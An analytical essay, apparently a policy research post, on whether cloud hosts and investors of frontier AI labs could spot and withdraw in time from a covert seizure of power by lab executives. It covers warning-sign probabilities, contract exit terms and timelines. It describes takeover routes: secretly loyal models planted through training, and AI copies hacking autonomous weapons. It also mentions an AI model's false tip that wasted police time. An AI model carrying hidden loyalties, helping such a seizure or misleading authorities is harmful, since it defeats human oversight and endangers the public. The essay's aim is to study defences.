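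OpenAI's closure of its video app, Sora, shows how a lab can shift resources away from customers. When OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, Sora was using a lot of computing power and all the frontier labs were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI told Information Age that the Sora research team was staying on to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. If executives diverted chips to a project of their own, a host might see much the same shift from customer work to research.

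Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which helped delay its Astra model by several weeks. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the company's October announcement that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. A host that saw a sudden drop in load, or a cluster with almost no outside traffic, could have been seeing the effects of a safety measure.

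Labs have reason to keep secrets from partners that compete with them. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity there to Anthropic, according to the filing that Willison quotes. In the clearest documented precaution from 2026, Anthropic limited the banks working on its stock-market listing to four-person teams and kept those bankers off OpenAI work for six months, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic would probably be at least as careful with a cloud host that trains a rival model.

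Fear of spying can also make a lab more secretive. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch, and that the company has begun to change its approach. Partners should expect OpenAI to become more secretive whether or not anyone there is misusing its models.

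Even a cluster of senior departures can have a commercial cause. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) links several departures from OpenAI to its decision to concentrate on ChatGPT.

### How many false alarms to expect

Nobody knows how often covert seizures happen or what signs they leave, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a covert seizure in any year, and a warning sign, such as an unexplained move of computing power to internal research, appears in 60% of years with a seizure and 10% of years without one.

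In 100,000 such years, 100 would include a seizure and 99,900 would not. The sign would appear in 60 of the years with a seizure and 9,990 of the years without one. Of the 10,050 years in which a partner saw the sign, 60 would include a seizure, or about 0.6%.

Each further sign of the same strength multiplies the odds of a seizure by six (60% divided by 10%), as long as one sign doesn't make another more likely, either within seizure years or within innocent years.

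| Independent signs seen | Seizure years with all of them | Innocent years with all of them | Probability of a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One | 60 | 9,990 | 0.6% |
| Two | 36 | 999 | 3.5% |
| Three | About 22 | About 100 | 18% |

Even a lab that shows all three signs is probably innocent. A partner that waited for all three before becoming suspicious would miss the roughly 78% of seizures that don't produce every sign. If it reacted to a single sign while watching five labs for ten years, it could expect about five false alarms and only a 3% chance of a real one. At those odds, asking the lab a question might be worthwhile, since it takes little effort.

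The starting probability matters a great deal. If the yearly chance of a seizure were 1 in 100, three signs would raise it to 69%, but if it were 1 in 10,000, the same signs would raise it only to 2%. Two partners who start with different estimates could therefore reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Some signs also appear in more than the assumed 10% of innocent years. OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld strong models in 2026. If labs did this in 60% of innocent years, as often as in seizure years, a withheld model would leave the probability of a seizure unchanged at 0.1%. The sign would become even less useful if labs adopted the internal-only policy their employees have debated.

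### Signs with a common cause

The signs a partner sees are rarely independent. A lab that discovers it has built a dangerous model has reason to withhold it, limit which staff can use it and move chips to safety testing. A partner would then see three signs that all result from the same discovery.

Dependence between signs can greatly weaken their combined evidence. If the first sign still multiplies the odds of a seizure by 6, but among years with that sign a second appears in 80% of seizure years and 50% of innocent ones, the second multiplies the odds by only 1.6. If a third follows those two in 90% of seizure years and 75% of innocent ones, it multiplies the odds by 1.2. Together the three signs multiply the odds by about 11.5, compared with 216 if they were independent, and the probability of a seizure reaches 1.1% instead of 18%.

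Reports from several partners may also share a single cause. If three hosts see customer traffic fall in the same week, they may all be seeing the effects of one service failure. That failure could also explain a reseller's weaker sales and a shareholder's disappointing accounts, which would then add little to what the hosts already knew.

### When an insider's documents outweigh vague signs

A single piece of evidence can be much stronger if it almost never appears in innocent years. Suppose an employee gives a partner internal messages in which an executive orders staff to train a secret loyalty into a model. Suppose such convincing documents reach a partner in 20% of seizure years and 1 in 10,000 innocent years.

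In 100,000 years, that would be 20 real cases and about 10 false ones, so the probability of a seizure would be 67%. The documents would multiply the odds of a seizure by 2,000, compared with 1,296 for four independent signs of the earlier kind together.

This depends on how often the documents are forged or misunderstood. If convincing but misleading documents appeared in 1 in 1,000 innocent years, the probability would be only 17%, about the same as for three independent signs. A partner that received such documents would learn more by checking whether they were real than by collecting additional vague signs.

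If the messages gave a site, a date and a number of chips, a host could compare them with its own records, much as Microsoft used its business records to check the Guardian's allegations about Unit 8200. If a match were six times as likely in a real case as in a false one, it would raise the probability of a real case from 67% to 92%. The records would confirm only that a project of that size existed, so the evidence of its purpose would still come from the documents.

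The absence of documents is only slightly reassuring, because in this example 80% of seizures produce none. A year without any would lower the probability of a seizure only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

### What each partner sees

A seizure is harder to tell from ordinary secrecy when each partner sees only part of the lab. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and five with Google and Broadcom, and access to chips at SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1, at about 0.3 gigawatts, would be about 3% of the total if the Amazon and Google-Broadcom deals were fully built. Anthropic also has a large supply commitment with Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

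Each host would also have a different idea of what is normal. Anthropic calls Amazon's cloud division its "training partner", so Amazon may see more training than other hosts do. The hosts supply different chips, including Google's own designs and Nvidia's, and an hour on one chip is not equivalent to an hour on another. If a lab also builds its own data centers, no host has meters or switches there.

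Investors see more of the lab than cloud hosts do, but in much less detail. Anthropic's announcement named more than 30 investors in a $65 billion funding round. It gave the size of the company's computing deals in gigawatts but didn't describe how the company would use the chips.

Investors also tend to ask about supply. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst asked how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract or construction, when that capacity would have electricity, and what delays would cost. Full answers would mainly help an investor estimate future sales.

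### What pooling could reveal

Suppose a lab divides its customer work equally among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and one of them sees that work fall by 20%. If the other three each see a rise of about 7%, the lab has moved the work. If they see no change, the lab's total customer work on rented chips has fallen by 5%, the same share as in the hidden-project example.

If cloud hosts pooled their records, they would avoid many false alarms and could detect changes that no host could measure alone. If they also compared chip-hours, they could see whether internal work had grown as customer work fell. Investors could add revenue figures, which would help show whether the lab had lost customers or stopped serving them. But the lab might have moved the work to its own buildings, and the pooled records would not show why any internal project existed.

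Contracts make it harder for investors and cloud hosts to pool what they observe. A host's agreement may forbid it to share information about a customer, and the confidentiality clause in NVCA's template would restrict investors similarly. The lab could consent to pooling in advance, but then its leaders would know what the investors and hosts were comparing.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because the hosts compete with one another. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court found that competing box makers had broken this law by exchanging price information. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), it explained that such exchanges are not always illegal, and that their legality depends largely on the structure of the industry and the kind of information. Few companies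 can supply a frontier lab, and their prices and spare capacity are sensitive, so a direct exchange between them would be risky.

An independent body could reduce the risk by collecting the hosts' figures and telling them only whether the lab's customer work had moved or shrunk. US antitrust agencies once treated some information exchanges in health care as safe if a third party managed them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure, with none contributing more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. Four hosts would have been too few to qualify, and waiting for the data to age would have added about 90 days to the detection time, *D*.

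A government could instead require each host to report to an official body, so that competitors never saw one another's figures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government measures to "facilitate monitoring and coordination", but its subject is labs slowing down AI development, and it does not propose that hosts pool their records.

### Signs ranked from most to least specific

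The ranking below is a judgement, because there are no known AI seizures to test it against. Most of the strongest signs come from people and records inside the lab, while the signs that partners can see directly mostly rank near the bottom.

| Rank | Sign | Who can see it | How specific it is | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A credible insider's documents describing a plan | Whoever the insider contacts | Very high if genuine | Forgery, or a misunderstood project |
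| 2 | Training records that show a deliberately planted loyalty | Some lab staff; evaluators with access to the records | High | A test model built for safety research |
| 3 | Leaders using internal models without the normal monitoring | Lab security staff; perhaps an embedded evaluator | Fairly high | An emergency repair or an authorised test |
| 4 | Management's account conflicting with a host's records | A director or partner able to compare them | Medium | A mistake, or different ways of counting |
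| 5 | Chip-hours missing from an agreed record of the lab's work | A host that receives attestations | Medium | Faulty chips, or a secret product |
| 6 | Several unexplained departures from one team | Lab staff; embedded engineers; sometimes the press | Low | Reorganisation, or better offers elsewhere |
| 7 | Fewer staff with access to the best models | Directors who ask; embedded engineers | Low | A safety pause, or fear of theft |
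| 8 | Computing power moved from customers to internal use | Each host in part; investors much later, if at all | Low | A new model in training, or a closed product |
| 9 | A strong model withheld from release | Resellers and the press, if they know it exists | Very low | Safety concerns, or a government request |
| 10 | Less information for partners | Investors and hosts | Very low | Competition, or preparation for a stock-market listing |

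## Whether a partner could withdraw in time

A partner that suspects a covert seizure still has to decide what to do, and may then have to give notice before it can leave. The condition given earlier, *D* + *W* < *S*, combined both delays in *W*. With *C* for the time to reach a decision and *N* for the notice period, it becomes:

*D* + *C* + *N* < *S*

*S* ends when withdrawal can no longer stop the attempt, which may be long before anyone openly takes power. For instance, once a secretly loyal model is running on an army's own computers, a cloud host cannot stop it by closing the lab's account.

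### How a cloud host can leave

The slowest way for a partner to withdraw is to end the contract on notice. SpaceX's lease with Anthropic has a 90-day notice clause, and IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports that SpaceX's deals with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI have similar ones. Throughout the notice period, the lab keeps the chips and its leaders know they will lose them.

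Suspension is much faster. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, if it determines that the customer has broken the agreement or created a security risk. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler little more than a day's notice before taking it offline over posts that encouraged violence. But anyone could read those posts, and Amazon had been complaining to Parler about them for weeks. Large labs also negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave, for example, would struggle to justify a similar suspension under its contract with OpenAI.

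A host can also turn off the power, whatever the contract allows. Doing so would risk a large claim for damages and cut off the lab's customers without warning, so a host would probably do it only if it was very sure of its evidence or had a government order.

If one host suddenly withdrew, the lab would still have chips elsewhere. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $276 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined, which it must pay even if it leaves the capacity unused. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* also describes most of the lab's computing deals as impossible to cancel. Both reports cover what Anthropic owes, not whether the hosts could leave early, and Anthropic had not filed the contracts by early November.

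The lab would also choose which work to drop. The hidden project in the earlier example needs 11,000 chips, while the SpaceX lease alone covered about 325,000 in June. If SpaceX left, executives could move the project to another host and cut service to customers instead. The withdrawal might badly damage the lab's business without stopping the seizure.

### The Colossus lease

According to SpaceX's stock-market filing of May 2026, which Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay rent of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, while capacity was still arriving. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

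Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, then described a much shorter commitment in posts on 28 May, a 180-day lease that either side could cancel afterwards on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes his promise of "a reasonable off-ramp" and his warning that SpaceX might need the chips back if computing became very scarce. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that the filing had not mentioned a six-month lease.

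SpaceX amended its prospectus a few days later. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, the new version allowed notice only after an initial three months. Three months plus the 90-day notice period is about 180 days, so Musk's 180-day figure may have included the notice period, although his wording suggests otherwise.

The companies have since expanded the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's account with the one in Anthropic's October filing. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. This comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the companies can reduce or cancel the spending under certain conditions.

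| Account of the lease | Monthly price | First possible notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's May filing | $1.25 billion | No waiting period given | 90 days after notice |
| Musk's posts, read literally | Not restated | After 180 days | About 270 days after the start |
| SpaceX's June prospectus | $1.25 billion | After three months | About 180 days after the start |
| Anthropic's October filing | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | January and March 2027, under separate agreements | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

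SpaceX therefore could not use the notice clause in early December 2026. If it had become suspicious of Anthropic on 5 December, it could not have exited for at least 117 days under one agreement and 176 days under the other.

Leaving would also cost SpaceX a lot of money. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. Anthropic and Google together now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

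SpaceX may be able to replace some of that income. It told the SEC in June that it could easily move the capacity to other customers, because AI computing was scarce, or use it for its own models. After reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). A threat by SpaceX to withdraw is therefore more credible to a lab than one from a host with no other use for its chips.

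### Musk's claim that SpaceX can "reclaim the compute"

When Anthropic announced the deal in early May, Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Such a right could cover a covert seizure and might let SpaceX withdraw without waiting for the notice period.

It is unclear whether the contract lets SpaceX withdraw over harm to humanity. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the press release did not mention such a right. SpaceX left the agreements out of its public filings, saying they were ordinary business contracts, and both companies have mentioned only notice when describing the exit terms. Willison (2026) assumes in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would decide what counted as harming humanity, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

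SpaceX would also need to find out about the harm. It can measure power and traffic at its own sites, but a hidden training run would look like any other. SpaceX would most likely learn of harmful actions from the news, a government or Anthropic itself. Even then, the threshold would be hard to apply. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip wasted some of the Philadelphia police's time, but few people would say it harmed humanity.

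Musk's wording also concerns what the AI has done. Training a loyalty into a model might harm nobody until the model acts on it, perhaps years later, and an executive could argue that the AI had only followed a person's orders. By the time SpaceX could show that Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity, *S* might already have passed.

If SpaceX acted earlier on weaker evidence, Anthropic could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has argued that, if computing became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the lease and offer it again at two or three times the price. Musk answered that SpaceX also bears a risk, since it would earn less if computing became cheap. SpaceX also trains Grok, which competes with Claude, so other hosts and the public might not believe a warning from SpaceX if it also demanded the chips back.

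### How an investor can leave

An investor can refuse to provide more money or sell its shares, but it cannot recover what the lab has already spent.

Google and Amazon each agreed to fund Anthropic in stages. Google promised $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion, promised $5 billion immediately and $20 billion later, subject to commercial milestones, as The News reports. Amazon's latest quarterly report lists $18 billion invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is $5 billion more than the $13 billion from its earlier investment and immediate commitment. If the extra $5 billion came from the staged money, $15 billion remains.

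The exhibits Rijo describes tie Google's later investment to revenue and Amazon's to units of computing capacity. A lab whose leaders were planning a seizure could meet both conditions by continuing to sell its models and take delivery of chips. To withdraw, Google or Amazon would then have to withhold money it seemed to owe, for a reason the agreement might not allow.

Broadcom's notes seem even less suited to a withdrawal. Their interest rate is higher during a "Breach Period", which implies that the lab can keep borrowing after at least some breaches.

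Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the offering price. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that any purchase would reduce what Anthropic could draw from a separate financing facility, so declining the option would leave that facility at its full size.

If Google and Amazon both withheld all their remaining funding, Anthropic would lose about $45 billion. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as showing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. PitchBook's earlier figures had suggested a much weaker position. The $131 billion would pay the full SpaceX rent for about 42 months. Withholding funding would mainly slow Anthropic's expansion, since *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini,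 2026) reports that the lab wants to build its own data centers. That pressure could take years to have an effect.

Selling shares takes no money from the lab, because another investor pays for them. A large sale could lower the share price and make it harder for the lab to raise money or reward its staff. But the sale would not weaken the founders' control much. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the non-voting shares its business partners hold generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, but the founders' company would keep its majority of the general vote. A partner whose suspicion came from confidential information might also be legally barred from selling until that information became public.

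### Slow and fast seizures

Whether any of these exits is quick enough depends on *S*, and Forethought describes routes to power that would run at very different speeds.

In the slow route, a secret loyalty passes from one generation of models to the next until loyal systems control military equipment. This could easily take years, because the lab has to train and release every generation, and armed forces have to buy, test and deploy the results. Forethought expects careful testing before military use, though it doubts that the tests would reliably find a secret loyalty.

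The fast route depends on AI that can do AI research. Such a system could improve so quickly that it would surpass experts in hacking, strategy and weapons design at about the same time, and a leading lab could run millions of copies. The copies could hack robots and autonomous weapons that an army already used, so the plotters would not have to wait for the army to buy systems from them. The plotters might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could be kept out of the way. This route requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, and armed forces that rely heavily on autonomous systems.

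A partner has more time to withdraw in the slow route but may see almost no sign of it, because the loyalty could enter a model during an ordinary training run. The fast route would probably use a lot of computing power. A host could measure that use but might mistake it for the automated research that Anthropic has told investors to expect.

### Two timelines: 255 days and 21 days

How quickly a partner can withdraw also depends on where its first evidence comes from. Suppose executives move chips to a hidden project on the first day of a quarter. A partner that relies on the lab's quarterly accounts waits 90 days for the quarter to end and 45 for the figures, then takes 30 days to decide and gives 90 days' notice. A host that monitors its own measurements might notice an anomaly after a week, investigate for two weeks and suspend the lab immediately.

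The table compares both with a slow seizure that takes three years (1,095 days) and a fast one that takes six weeks (42 days). All the figures are illustrative.

| | Quarterly accounts, then notice | Measured anomaly, then suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, *D* | 90 + 45 = 135 days | 7 days |
| Decision, *C* | 30 days | 14 days |
| Notice, *N* | 90 days | 0 days |
| Total | 255 days | 21 days |
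| Against a three-year seizure | 840 days to spare | 1,074 days to spare |
| Against a six-week seizure | 213 days too late | 21 days to spare |

Accounts could not reveal the fast seizure in time, because it would be over before the quarter ended. For the slow one, even much later detection could be enough. If *D* were 23 months, the median for the executive frauds in ACFE's study, a partner that then took 30 days to decide and gave 90 days' notice would still withdraw about nine months before the seizure was complete. But many frauds are never caught, and a secret loyalty might never appear in the accounts.

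The 21-day timeline could easily be too short. Microsoft took 50 days to act on the Guardian's allegations about Unit 8200, and a decision that slow would bring the total to 57 days, longer than the six weeks the seizure takes. If the host could not suspend the lab and had to give 90 days' notice, the total would be 111 days. The timeline also depends on the host treating an anomaly as a reason to suspect a seizure, even though nearly all anomalies have innocent causes.

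A host that suspended a lab on such weak evidence would risk a lot of money. At $3.1 billion a month, 90 days of rent from Anthropic is worth about $9.3 billion to SpaceX, not counting any damages. In the earlier example of false alarms, the chance of a seizure after a single warning sign was 0.6%. If suspension always stopped a seizure and SpaceX could not rent the chips to anyone else, acting on that sign would be worthwhile only if preventing a seizure were worth at least $1.6 trillion to SpaceX. An insider's documents, which raised the chance to 67%, would lower that figure to about $14 billion.

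Society might well value preventing a coup at more than $1.6 trillion. But SpaceX's shareholders would pay for the false alarms, while most of the benefit would go to other people. A host acting alone is therefore likely to wait for better evidence, which adds to *D*, or to ask the lab for an explanation, which adds to *C* and warns anyone who is guilty.

### Deterrence with imperfect sight

Partners would probably miss a seizure, but they might still deter one because the lab's leaders cannot be sure it would go unnoticed. An executive does not know every measurement a host keeps, what an embedded engineer has told colleagues, or which employee might contact an investor.

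Suppose a leader would gain *G* from a successful seizure and lose *L* if someone stopped it, and that the chance of being stopped is *p*. The attempt is worthwhile to that leader only if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

A 50% chance of failure is enough to deter someone who would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding. If they would lose three times as much, 25% is enough. Frontier lab executives already have a lot of money and influence to lose, and could also go to prison. On this argument, partners do not need to see everything, as long as they add enough to the risk that employees, evaluators and governments already create.

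Small risks add up over a long attempt. If insiders have a 2% chance of stopping a seizure in any month, they have a 52% chance over three years. If partners add one percentage point a month, the combined chance over three years rises to 67%. A leader who would have gone ahead with a 52% chance of being stopped might well be deterred by a 67% chance. Over six weeks, however, the combined chance is less than 5%, so this deterrence works much better against slow attempts than fast ones.

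Forethought also sees hope in the possibility that leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. It values safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone. A cloud host's control of its own buildings is one of these, since a lab's chief executive, who can dismiss a safety researcher, cannot order SpaceX to keep the power on. Andrew Moore, the former head of Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that, at the moment, whoever controls the data center controls how AI is applied.

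The vagueness of Musk's threat could strengthen deterrence, because Anthropic's leaders cannot tell exactly what would trigger it. But deterrence also requires the lab to expect better treatment if it behaves well. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving for two years and attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind. If SpaceX might take the chips back for its own reasons, Anthropic has to prepare for that whether or not anyone there is planning a seizure. Moore expected it to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead, and those plans would also soften the effect of a withdrawal meant to stop a seizure.

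### When the lab no longer needs its partners

Partners may lose the power to stop a seizure as the evidence for one grows, which is the best argument against relying on them. Early on, the lab needs their chips and money, but the partners have only weak signs that usually turn out to be innocent. Clear evidence may come only after the lab has trained the models it needs, built its own data centers, or earned enough to replace an investor. A host may also become more reluctant to leave as the lab accounts for more of its revenue.

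Withdrawal also would not stop a finished model from running elsewhere. If a government or army already holds copies on its own machines, closing the lab's accounts could prevent further training, but those copies would keep running. People who had taken control of part of a state might also be able to order a host to keep supplying the lab.

Even if a seizure takes three years, a partner may therefore have much less time to act. If loyal models reached an army's computers after eight months, *S* would be about 243 days. The 255-day withdrawal would then finish 12 days too late, even though the open seizure of power would still be more than two years away.
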